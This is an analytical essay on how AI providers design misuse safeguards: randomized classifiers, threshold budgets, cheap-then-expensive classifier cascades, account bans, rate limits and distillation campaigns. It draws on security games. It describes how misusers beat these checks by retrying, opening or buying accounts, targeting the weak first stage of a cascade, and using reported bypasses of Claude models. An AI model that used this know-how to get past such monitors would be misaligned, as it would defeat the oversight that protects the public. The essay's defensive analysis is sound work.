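In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the effect of repeated attempts the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a classifier makes a fresh random choice each time and blocks a request with probability *p*, the chance that it blocks all of *N* identical requests is *pᴺ*, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. If the provider fixes the random choice in advance, the classifier treats identical exchanges the same way every time.

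In one experiment, an image classifier took a majority vote among noisy copies of each picture. When it drew fresh noise for each attempt, its accuracy against a persistent attacker fell as the attempts added up, even with 100 copies per vote. Its accuracy stayed level when it used the same noise every time.

They also compared fixed and fresh noise against attackers who adjust an input instead of repeating it. For two of the three defences, the choice made almost no difference. The third classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern, which is in some tension with the paper's advice to avoid randomness where possible. However, switching between three fixed patterns brought accuracy back to 88%, so this defence needed very little variation.

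An attacker can beat a randomized defence without relying on luck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, warns that even an enormous number of possible random choices may add little protection, because an input that works against a moderate number of them will often work against the rest. For example, a misuser could send each of several wordings 20 times and keep the one that gets through most often.

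The natural response is to reuse the same random noise for every input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to draw several sets of noise in advance and take the majority verdict across them. This stops misusers from succeeding just by resubmitting the same input, but it produces a fixed classifier that they can study. To stay less predictable, a provider could draw new noise for each account or each week.

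| When the provider draws | How a misuser gets another draw | What a misuser can learn |
|---|---|---|
| For every request | Sends the request again | Which wordings succeed most often |
| Once for each account | Opens another account | What this account can get through |
| Once a week for everyone | Waits until next week | What everyone can get through this week |

Drawing once for each account works only if accounts are hard to obtain. Suppose a given request gets through on one account in ten. Repeating it from the same account achieves nothing, but a misuser with 22 accounts has a 90% chance of getting it through on at least one. The protection is weak if opening an account takes only an email address, but stronger if each account needs a new payment card or if the provider uses account linking to give a returning misuser the same draw.

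A single weekly draw that applies to everyone removes this reason to open more accounts. But one misuser who finds a gap can tell all the others, who then in effect know the draw before they act and can use the gap until the week ends.

For blocking, a reasonable compromise is to fix the random draw for each person, as far as account linking allows, and change it occasionally. Repeating a request may still work, because the model may word its answer differently each time and so give the classifier a new exchange to score. Silent random review can use a fresh draw for each request, since every repeat gives reviewers another chance to find the misuser.

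### Fairness, appeals and distrust

Random blocking treats identical users differently. If two biologists ask the same question, one may get an answer while the other is blocked. Geary and Gouk accept that this raises valid questions about fairness, and that a mixture of classifiers can reject honest people whom a single classifier would have accepted. They reply that a fixed classifier strict enough to discourage cheating also rejects some honest people, often those least able to work around it. That is a fair point, but the random block will probably still seem unfair to the biologist who gets it.

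The objection is weaker against random review. A ticket inspector may pick train passengers at random, but the fine still depends on whether the passenger has a ticket. Similarly, a provider can choose exchanges at random and ban users only for what reviewers find in them. Users whose exchanges are reviewed still lose some privacy, so the provider should tell all users in advance that it reviews a random sample.

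Random blocks are also hard to explain and to appeal. If an appeal ran the classifier again with a new draw, both honest users and misusers could keep appealing until a draw allowed the request. A person should instead judge the appeal on the content of the request, and the provider should record which classifier it used so that staff can reproduce the original decision. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* gives consistency as a reason to remove randomness from critical decisions.

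Outsiders may doubt that checks were assigned at random, especially if members of one group seem to face more checks than others. Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness, which would also make the provider's commitment more credible to misusers.

The provider's own staff may also distrust the random draw. One of PROTECT's users in Boston noticed that the same patrol area kept appearing in the schedule and concluded that the schedule was not random. The program was working correctly, as it was with the missing 4 o'clock starts. An and colleagues explain that it gave this area about ten times the value of the areas that boats rarely visited.

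Staff who mistake such patterns for faults can seriously weaken the defence by correcting them. PROTECT let users add constraints to a schedule and run the program again. This is useful when a boat is out of service, but using it to remove repeats changes the probabilities. Suppose a provider inspects all of one domain, A or B, each day and chooses A with a probability of 0.625. About one five-day week in ten will consist entirely of A. If a manager finds this suspicious and forbids inspecting the same domain two days running, the schedule will alternate between A and B, and a misuser who notices will know each day which domain is uninspected.

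## Setting classifier thresholds

The provider can choose at random which flagged exchanges people read, but it still has to set a threshold on the classifier's scores to decide which exchanges to flag. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate (the share of harmful exchanges flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless exchanges flagged).

### What false positives use up

Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and that the classifier has three settings.

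| Setting | False-positive rate | Catch rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.1% | 60% | 60 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 80% | 80 | 5,000 |
| Strict | 1% | 90% | 90 | 10,000 |

Moving from the medium setting to the strict one catches ten more harmful exchanges and adds 5,000 false flags. More than 99% of the strict setting's flags are false because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones.

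The burden of a false flag depends on what it triggers. Blocking an answer frustrates an honest user, running a second classifier takes computation, and a human check uses part of the review budget. A false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable for triggering a second automated check but far too high for blocking. The provider therefore has a limited budget of false positives, which it can divide among domains much as police divide patrols among terminals.

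### Dividing the budget between two domains

Suppose the average false-positive rate may never exceed 0.55%, and two domains have equal traffic. An uncaught request is worth 10 to a misuser in the first domain and 4 in the second, and a caught one is worth nothing. The medium setting misses 20% of harmful requests, so a harmful request in the first domain has an expected value of 2 to the misuser.

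| Plan | Average false-positive rate | Misuser expects from first domain | Misuser expects from second domain | Misuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium on both | 0.5% | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Strict on first, loose on second | 0.55% | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random switching: strict and loose two-thirds of the time, medium on both one-third | 0.5% or 0.55% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If *p* is the share of time on the strict-and-loose plan, the misuser expects to gain 2 − *p* from the first domain and 0.8 + 0.8*p* from the second. These are equal when *p* is two-thirds. Switching helps only if the misuser cannot see which plan is in force. A misuser who can see it gains 1.6 under the strict-and-loose plan and 2 under the other, or 1.73 on average, so the provider would do better to keep the strict-and-loose plan all the time.

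Switching helps here only because the classifier has three settings, whereas most classifiers allow any threshold. If the catch rate rises in a straight line between the settings, the provider could fix the false-positive rate at 0.85% in the first domain and 0.25% in the second. It would then catch 87% of harmful requests in the first domain and 67.5% in the second, and the misuser would expect a payoff of 1.3 from either domain, even knowing both rates.

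The best plan also depends on how much traffic each domain has. If the first domain had only 10% of the traffic, the provider could use the strict setting there and the medium one in the second domain while staying within its limit, because 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.55%. The misuser's best option would then be worth only 1. Guarding a narrow, dangerous domain strictly therefore adds little to the overall rate, provided that the classifier can tell which requests belong to that domain.

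### Thresholds for individual users

In the closest published game, Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015) treat the choice of e-mail filtering thresholds as a Stackelberg security game. Their paper, *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, considers an attacker who sends malicious messages to a few carefully chosen people, and an organisation that can filter some people's mail more strictly than others'.

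For each user *u*, the organisation chooses *fᵤ*, the probability that a malicious e-mail gets through. A lower *fᵤ* means a higher false-positive probability, FP(*fᵤ*). The attacker sees these choices and picks a limited number of users. The organisation's expected loss is

(sum over attacked users of *fᵤLᵤ*) + (sum over all users of *fᵤNᵤ* + FP(*fᵤ*)*Cᵤ*),

where *Lᵤ* is the damage from targeted e-mails that reach the user, *Nᵤ* is the damage from ordinary malicious e-mails, and *Cᵤ* is the cost of losing legitimate mail.

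The attacker targets the users with the highest values of *fᵤLᵤ*, so the best defence gives many users the same value, Λ. If Λ is 0.4, a finance director with an *L* of 4 gets a filter that lets 10% of malicious e-mails through, and a colleague with an *L* of 2 gets one that lets 20% through. Someone with an *L* of 0.3 can never reach 0.4, so that person's threshold depends only on ordinary spam and lost mail. A few users may stay above Λ because a stricter filter would do more harm through lost mail than it would prevent. A program can find the best thresholds by searching over Λ alone.

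Laszka and colleagues tested the method on two public e-mail collections, with 31 invented users. They compared it with two uniform thresholds, one set for an attacker who picks users at random and the other for an attacker who always picks the users whose compromise would do the most damage. The personalised thresholds gave lower losses on both collections, however many users the attacker targeted. The simulated attacker followed the model for which the personalised thresholds were optimal, so they could not have done worse than the uniform ones, and no organisation used them in the study.

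The formula carries over to a provider fairly well if each user is replaced by a domain. *L* is then the harm from misusers who compare domains, *N* the harm from those who go to one domain whatever its threshold, and *C* the loss from false positives. The assumption that the attacker chooses a recipient but does not rewrite the message to lower its score carries over less well.

Two later papers relax other assumptions. *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, 2016) considers attackers who send e-mails one after another. In its experiments, thresholds designed for such attackers did significantly better than two existing methods. *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik, 2016) lets independent users choose their own thresholds and finds that any equilibrium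 is also the best outcome for the group. That result is more encouraging than the earlier example, in which ten defenders together overspent on protection. But it offers little reassurance about AI providers, because much of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders.

### Screening airport passengers

An airport checkpoint also resembles a provider's classifiers in that it has to check everyone, though almost everyone passing through is harmless. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models this as a threat screening game. The researchers developed the game with the TSA, which was then screening about 800 million passengers a year and planning to match each passenger's screening to their risk level and flight.

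The screener sorts passengers into categories by risk level and flight and assigns each passenger to a "team", a combination of checks such as an X-ray machine and a metal detector. Each type of equipment can handle a limited number of passengers an hour, and each team has a known probability of detecting each method of attack. The attacker observes the probabilities with which the screener assigns passengers in each category to the teams, then chooses a flight, a time and a method, but cannot choose the risk level the TSA has given them.

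In one example, nine passengers fall into three equal categories, and two types of equipment can each check six people. Everyone must go through at least one check, which uses nine of the 12 places, so only three passengers can go through both. The screener could choose these three by picking one at random from each category, or give more of the double checks to the flight that attackers value most.

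Brown and colleagues report results from simulations, averaged over 30 randomly generated games for each setting, but no trial at a checkpoint. Screening by both risk level and flight gave the screener a better result than screening by risk level alone or treating everyone the same. The game is hard to solve exactly, partly because no feasible assignment of passengers can produce some of the attractive screening probabilities, a problem that the first anti-poaching patrols also had. A faster method in the paper matched the best possible result in the games tested.

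A provider needs to account for both the capacity that harmless people use up, which only the airport model includes, and the cost of false alarms, which only the e-mail model includes. It could combine the two by adding a cost for false alarms to the airport model.

Some providers already vary screening by user, much as the TSA offers quicker checks to passengers who have passed a background check. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to some models with more permissive biology safeguards. In the airport model, varying screening this way is safe only to the extent that attackers cannot choose their own category. Misusers who can buy or steal a verified account will have a strong incentive to do so.

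### A cheap check before an expensive one

Constitutional Classifiers++, the system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, uses two thresholds to protect against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final version works as follows:

1. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already done most of the computation.
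2. If the score passes a first threshold, a separate classifier built on a small language model examines the exchange. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and flags the exchange for refusal if the result passes a second threshold. This happened to 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges.

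A mistake at the first stage costs some computation, while one at the second costs a user an answer, so the first threshold can be much lower. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a cascade as

cost of first stage + (share escalated × cost of second stage).

Suppose the first stage adds 0.1% to the cost of running the model, and the second would add 25% if it ran on every exchange. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of exchanges to the second, the two together add about 1.5%. If it escalates 20%, they add about 5%. Anthropic puts the overhead of its final system at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

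The paper compares four versions. A bypass is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts by testers | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
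| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are very large and well established. The evidence that the final system is harder to bypass is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk bypass, after 30 hours of work. If the final system were as easy to bypass as the first cascade, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding at most one such bypass in that many attempts. The versions also protected different models, and the test questions and rewards changed along the way.

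No tester found a universal bypass of the final system, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the reward programme had not found one for the first cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A classifier can reduce a misuser's payoff even when it fails to catch the request, because disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. The difference between the disguises suggests that a persistent misuser could find one that reduces accuracy less.

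### How a cascade differs from a game solution

A cascade allocates scarce checking by running its second stage on every exchange that scores above the first threshold and on no others. In a security game, the defender would choose this coverage by predicting where misusers would go in response. For the first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

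This works well if future attacks resemble past ones. But a misuser who learns to get a low score from the probe will never face the stronger classifier. The earlier cascade study describes this weakness. In its tests, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the first stage screened out exchanges that the second would have wrongly flagged. However, the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and the advantage could disappear once attackers targeted the weaker stage.

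A game solution would also give more coverage to exchanges that could do more harm. In the published design, the two thresholds depend on how suspicious an exchange looks and give no separate weight to the damage an answer could do.

A provider could reduce the first weakness by also sending a random 0.5% of low-scoring exchanges to the second stage. This would add only about 9% to the second stage's work. Any one harmful exchange would probably not be selected, but if a misuser sent 1,000 of them, the second stage would have a 99% chance of examining at least one.

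### Thresholds on newer models

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 account for harm more directly. Anthropic intends them to block everything in the most dangerous category, such as writing ransomware. For now, it also expects them to block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. The classifiers allow many low-risk requests but still block a large fraction as part of the safety margin. They should allow ordinary debugging.

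Besides catching ambiguous requests, the margin limits what misusers gain from small bypasses. Many bypasses get a misuser only slightly past the classifier. If the provider has set the boundary well inside the range of harmless requests, such a misuser gains access to requests that were probably safe anyway.

In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, blocking the technique prevented little harm directly, and honest programmers bore most of the burden. Blocking it may still have been worthwhile if similar techniques could have got more dangerous help from Fable 5.

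Providers can also improve the trade-off itself by building a better classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rewritten rules. In tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Some of the drop came from a narrower safety margin, and some from the classifier better distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones. Anthropic says the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests but does not report what share of them each version catches, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduced protection, if at all.

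Anthropic's later system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model has greater cyber abilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so some honest requests inside the margin may not count as false positives.

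Anthropic has also added a check that can tolerate more false positives. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model receives a short instruction after each response to assess the conversation for misuse and give it a priority score for human review. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

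These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, but this finding does not show how much misuse remains undetected.

### Why catch rates fall

Suppose misusers use 20 techniques equally often, and a classifier catches every attempt with 18 of them and none with the other two. Its catch rate is 90%. If half the misusers whose techniques fail switch to the two that work, the catch rate drops to 45% without any change to the classifier. A catch rate measured on past attacks averages over choices misusers made before they knew what the classifier would catch. The 99% figure for the technique in the Amazon report is even narrower, since it covers only that technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier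 to block.

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) simulates this kind of adaptation. A regulator trains detection models on eight days of transactions and freezes suspicious accounts over the next two days. The adversary infers the threshold from which accounts are frozen and changes its behaviour. When the threshold was fixed, the adversary split its transactions by a factor of 2.3 and cut their frequency to 65% of the original, and detection got worse. It hardly changed its behaviour when the policy strongly rewarded early detection, and performance fell by only 1.2%. The size of the effect depends on the researchers' formula for the cost of adapting, which may not suit misusers who can reword a prompt in seconds.

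Like the rangers, a provider has records only of what it inspected. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) find in *Dynamic Monitoring* that an inspector who values the data from monitoring will keep watching, and that this lowers the rate of offences. This is another reason for a provider to keep sampling exchanges that look safe.

### When more monitoring does not reduce harm

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can redesign a harmful practice after the regulator catches it, so that the regulator has to detect the new version. Depending on the costs, the firm complies from the start, uses the practice until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning it indefinitely.

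Better detection may have no effect at first, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a misuser gains 1 unit a day from a technique until the provider blocks it, and must give up 4 units to develop a replacement.

| Average time before a block | Gain from each new technique | Misuser's response | Techniques blocked in 30 days | Days of harm in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 | Develops another | 3 | 30 |
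| 5 days | 5 | Develops another | 6 | 30 |
| 3 days | 3 | Stops | 1 | 3 |

Halving the time to block from ten days to five doubles the provider's workload and leaves the harm unchanged. Cutting it to three days makes redesign unprofitable, so the misuser gives up after the first block. If AI tools halve the cost of a new technique to 2, the misuser keeps going even when blocked after three days. Jin and colleagues similarly find that investment in monitoring must pass a threshold before it deters redesign, and that the threshold rises if the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply.

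This is a theoretical result about regulators and firms. A related article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, argues that the same pattern applies to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where evasion is widespread. Redesign takes far more effort for some kinds of AI misuse than for others. Rewording a request for a scam e-mail takes almost no effort, so a provider could block each version within minutes and still face another. The one high-risk bypass of Constitutional Classifiers++ took 30 hours to find. A provider that blocked such techniques within a day or two might well discourage people from looking for them.

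Lowering the threshold does not always speed up the detection of misuse. Jin and colleagues find that when people have too little time to check everything the AI flags, its false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively it monitors. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 randomly chosen flags from the million exchanges in the first example. They will find about 57 harmful exchanges with the loose setting, 16 with the medium one and only nine with the strict one.

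## Rate limits, account bans and repeated attempts

The analogy between airports and AI systems is weakest after a failed attempt. At an airport, the police usually arrest an attacker who fails, which ends the campaign, but a misuser whose request to an AI system fails can send another within seconds, often losing nothing. A security game can still model this, but only if it includes what the misuser loses with each failure.

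### Retries and the price of an account

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and the provider does nothing else. The chance that it catches 50 independent attempts in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a misuser who tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. With a catch rate of 99%, the misuser needs about 525 attempts for the same chance, which take about eight seconds to send at 4,000 requests a minute.

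Now suppose the provider blocks the request and bans the account every time it catches one. Let *p* be the catch rate, *k* the cost of replacing an account, *V* the value of a success to the misuser, and *F* the average number of accounts lost before a success. With probability 1 − *p*, the first attempt succeeds and the misuser loses nothing. With probability *p*, the misuser loses one account and is back at the start. Therefore

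*F* = *p*(1 + *F*), which gives *F* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.9, the misuser loses nine accounts on average, so bans deter the attack only if *k* is more than *V*/9. In general, they deter it only if

*k* > *V*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

Past losses don't change this calculation. If the first attempt was worth making, another attempt is still worth making after 20 bans, as long as the misuser still has money.

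| Catch rate | Accounts lost before a success, on average | Account cost that deters a misuser who values success at $900 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | More than $900 |
| 90% | 9 | More than $100 |
| 99% | 99 | More than $9.09 |
| 99.9% | 999 | More than $0.90 |

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% has the same effect as multiplying the price of an account by 11. Either may be enough to deter a scam worth a few dollars. But no plausible account price would deter a group that wants to kill thousands of people. Against such a group, the provider has to rely on catching the requests and, if it can identify the sender, on the police.

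Fines for fare evasion work much like bans. As Yin and colleagues point out, many riders might consider travelling without a ticket. Those who do can try again the next day. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and anyone caught without one pays the fare plus a $98 fine. Buying a ticket is cheaper on average once inspectors check more than 2% of riders. If those caught instead paid the fare and lost a $5 travel card, inspectors would have to check about 29%. A ban is closer to losing the card, because the provider usually can't collect anything from the misuser afterwards.

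The transit agency also earns money from fines, while a provider loses a paying customer with each ban. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

Retries also change the best way to divide inspection. In the two-domain example, the best split for a single attempt covers 62.5% of domain A and limits the misuser's expected payoff to 1.75. If the misuser keeps trying until one request succeeds, losing 2 for each failure, the same split gives an expected payoff of 4.67 from A and 2.8 from B. The best split then covers about 71% of A and gives an expected payoff of 3.17 from either domain, almost twice the single-attempt figure.

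### When attempts are not independent

If a classifier always gives identical requests the same score, a misuser who knows only one wording has a 10% chance of success, no matter how many times they try.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests to Anthropic's model Claude, each using a different technique to extract its normally hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Even a 99.9% catch rate would have left the lab with about 12 working techniques. Bans deter a misuser who loses nine accounts but gets 100 useful answers from a technique before the provider blocks it only if an account costs more than about 11 times the value of one answer.

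The misuser also learns from failed attempts which wordings to avoid, while the provider can use those attempts to train its classifier and recognise the same person's next account. If the catch rate rises to 95% after the first ban, the misuser will lose 19 more accounts on average instead of nine.

The formula holds only if the provider also blocks the answer when it catches the misuser. If a reviewer finds the request a week later, the misuser loses the account but keeps the answer. With a 90% chance of such a late ban, an account has to cost more than *V*/0.9 to deter the misuser, which is ten times the threshold when the provider also blocks the answer.

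### How many flags should lead to a ban

Few providers would want to close an account after a single flag, because classifiers make mistakes. The next table shows the effect of waiting for more flags if the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and each honest user sends 1,000 exchanges.

| Flags before a ban | Accounts a misuser loses before a success | Account cost needed to deter | Honest users banned |
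|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.11*V* | 39% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.37*V* | 1.4% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.69*V* | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9*V* | Practically none |

Banning users after three flags seems much better than banning them after one, because it prevents nearly all mistaken bans, though it makes bans a little over three times weaker as a deterrent. The real figures would be less favourable because some honest users trigger far more false flags than others. A virologist may set off the biology classifier every day, while most users never do, so a provider that only counts flags will repeatedly ban the same kinds of honest people.

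### What a rate limit does

A rate limit gives the provider time to act by capping each account's attempts in a given period. It doesn't change the chance of catching a request or the cost of an account.

Suppose a classifier blocks 99.9% of harmful requests, and reviewers close a misuser's account after two days. Without a limit, the misuser can send tens of thousands of requests in that time and will almost certainly succeed. With a limit of 50 requests a day, the account allows 100 attempts and has a 9.5% chance of success, so the misuser loses between nine and ten accounts on average before succeeding. If reviewers take one day instead of two, the average rises to between 19 and 20. Halving the limit would have the same effect, because the number of attempts per account is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days until a ban.

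Extra accounts quickly undo this, because the limit applies to each account and the misuser can choose how many to use. A misuser with 20 accounts running at once can make 1,000 attempts on the first day, with a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

A limit of 50 requests a day would also make the service useless to many programmers, whose software may send that many in a minute. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports on a lawsuit by subscribers who accuse Anthropic of misleading them about how much use its expensive plans include. Anthropic denies this, and the case isn't about misuse, but it suggests that heavy users would object to tight general limits. A provider could instead limit only requests in its most dangerous domains, which would affect biologists and security researchers but go unnoticed by most customers.

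### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

The best public evidence about repeated bans concerns distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies often distill their own models, but some have secretly distilled competitors' models on a large scale. Companies that copy competitors this way are not typical misusers, since each answer they collect may be harmless on its own, but they face the same bans and rate limits.

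In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The companies used proxy services, which resell access to AI models through networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. In a memo to Congress the same month, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

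Anthropic's September report gives enough detail to calculate the average use per account, shown in the last column. The average assumes that every account was active throughout.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
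| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu but not the other two, whose accounts were no busier than an ordinary user's. Even Alibaba's average was far below Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5, under which a single account could send 3 million requests in under 13 hours. The companies probably needed thousands of accounts mainly to hide the pattern and survive bans, and less to get around rate limits.

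According to Anthropic, Alibaba was prepared for account bans. It used two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000, and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic was reporting on a competitor, but its findings make economic sense. If accounts are cheap and each provides hundreds of useful answers, a company can treat the loss of thousands of them as a business expense.

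The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many people a provider has stopped. A million bans might represent a million people or 50 networks with 20,000 accounts each. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). The figure fell to 690,000 in the next half-year, then rose to 1.45 million and to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect better detection, more misuse or more replacement accounts.

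Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. These methods seem to work mainly by making each account less useful. If *V* in the formula falls by a factor of ten, so does the account cost needed for deterrence. This is easier to achieve against distillation, where a provider can withhold the reasoning and still answer the question, than against someone who needs only the answer.

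### Making accounts harder to replace

A misuser will use the cheapest way of getting an account, so *k* is the cost of that route. Misusers can sign up with a disposable e-mail address and a virtual payment card, steal someone else's account or pay a reseller. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most. Tightening these checks is sensible, but it can raise *k* only to the cost of the next-cheapest route.

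Bans have less effect on misusers who buy access from a reseller or steal it. Anthropic found one reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a reseller pays $60 for an account and divides the cost among 12 customers, a ban costs each of them only $5. Thieves lose even less. Criminals stole one company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning that account would have stopped the attacks for a while, but it would have hurt the victim more than the criminals.

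Payment checks can require a different real card for each new account. They are relatively easy for honest customers, who usually need to pay anyway, but less effective against people with stolen cards.

**Account linking** increases how much a misuser loses when one account is caught. Suppose the misuser has 20 accounts that cost $5 each. If the provider bans only the account it catches, the misuser loses $5. If it also finds and bans half of the other 19, the average loss is $52.50. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. The misuser can respond by giving every account its own card, connection and schedule, but each account then costs more.

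To link a misuser's accounts, the provider may have to leave some of them open while it investigates, and the misuser can keep using those. The provider can also link unrelated users' accounts by mistake, since students may share a university network and employees may share a company card.

**Identity checks** probably raise *k* the most, because a person can open many e-mail accounts but has only one face and a few official documents. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. According to Times of AI's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Verification Policy*, users must show a government-issued photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Misusers may still be able to buy a verified account or pay someone to pass the check.

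**Restrictions on new accounts** make a replacement account less useful than the one it replaces. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that stops customers from editing the messages or instructions around Claude's reasoning, which is a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. On several models, including Claude Fable 5.1, the rule applies only to new API accounts. This spares existing customers but gives distillers a reason to buy or steal older accounts. On Fable 5.2, the rule applies to everyone.

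**Restricted-access programmes** go further by offering the most dangerous abilities only to approved people or institutions. A member who misuses them may lose an approval that took weeks to get, and perhaps their professional reputation. Anthropic has found no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is publicly available. This is encouraging, but barriers other than the penalty may have made such attempts harder, or Anthropic may have missed them.

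Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins. This work could lead to either painkillers or weapons, and the biology classifier let most of it through by design. Anthropic banned the accounts because the researchers were in unsupported regions. In cases like these, a stricter classifier would also block honest drug researchers, so knowing who the user is probably helps more than examining the request more closely.

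### A safety case based on misusers' effort

A provider needs some estimate of whether these obstacles are high enough. One approach is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Developers can argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards control them, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out the argument from safeguards for a hypothetical developer. They measure the time that misusers would need to get around the safeguards:

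1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm.
2. A red team, a group paid to break the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer doesn't actually ban its members, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores.
3. A separate red team tries to get around the identity checks. Its results, adjusted by experts for illegal methods that the team can't use, determine how much time to add for each ban.
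4. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows how much evasion time a misuser needs for a given number of answers.
5. A model converts this delay into an estimate of the additional harm.

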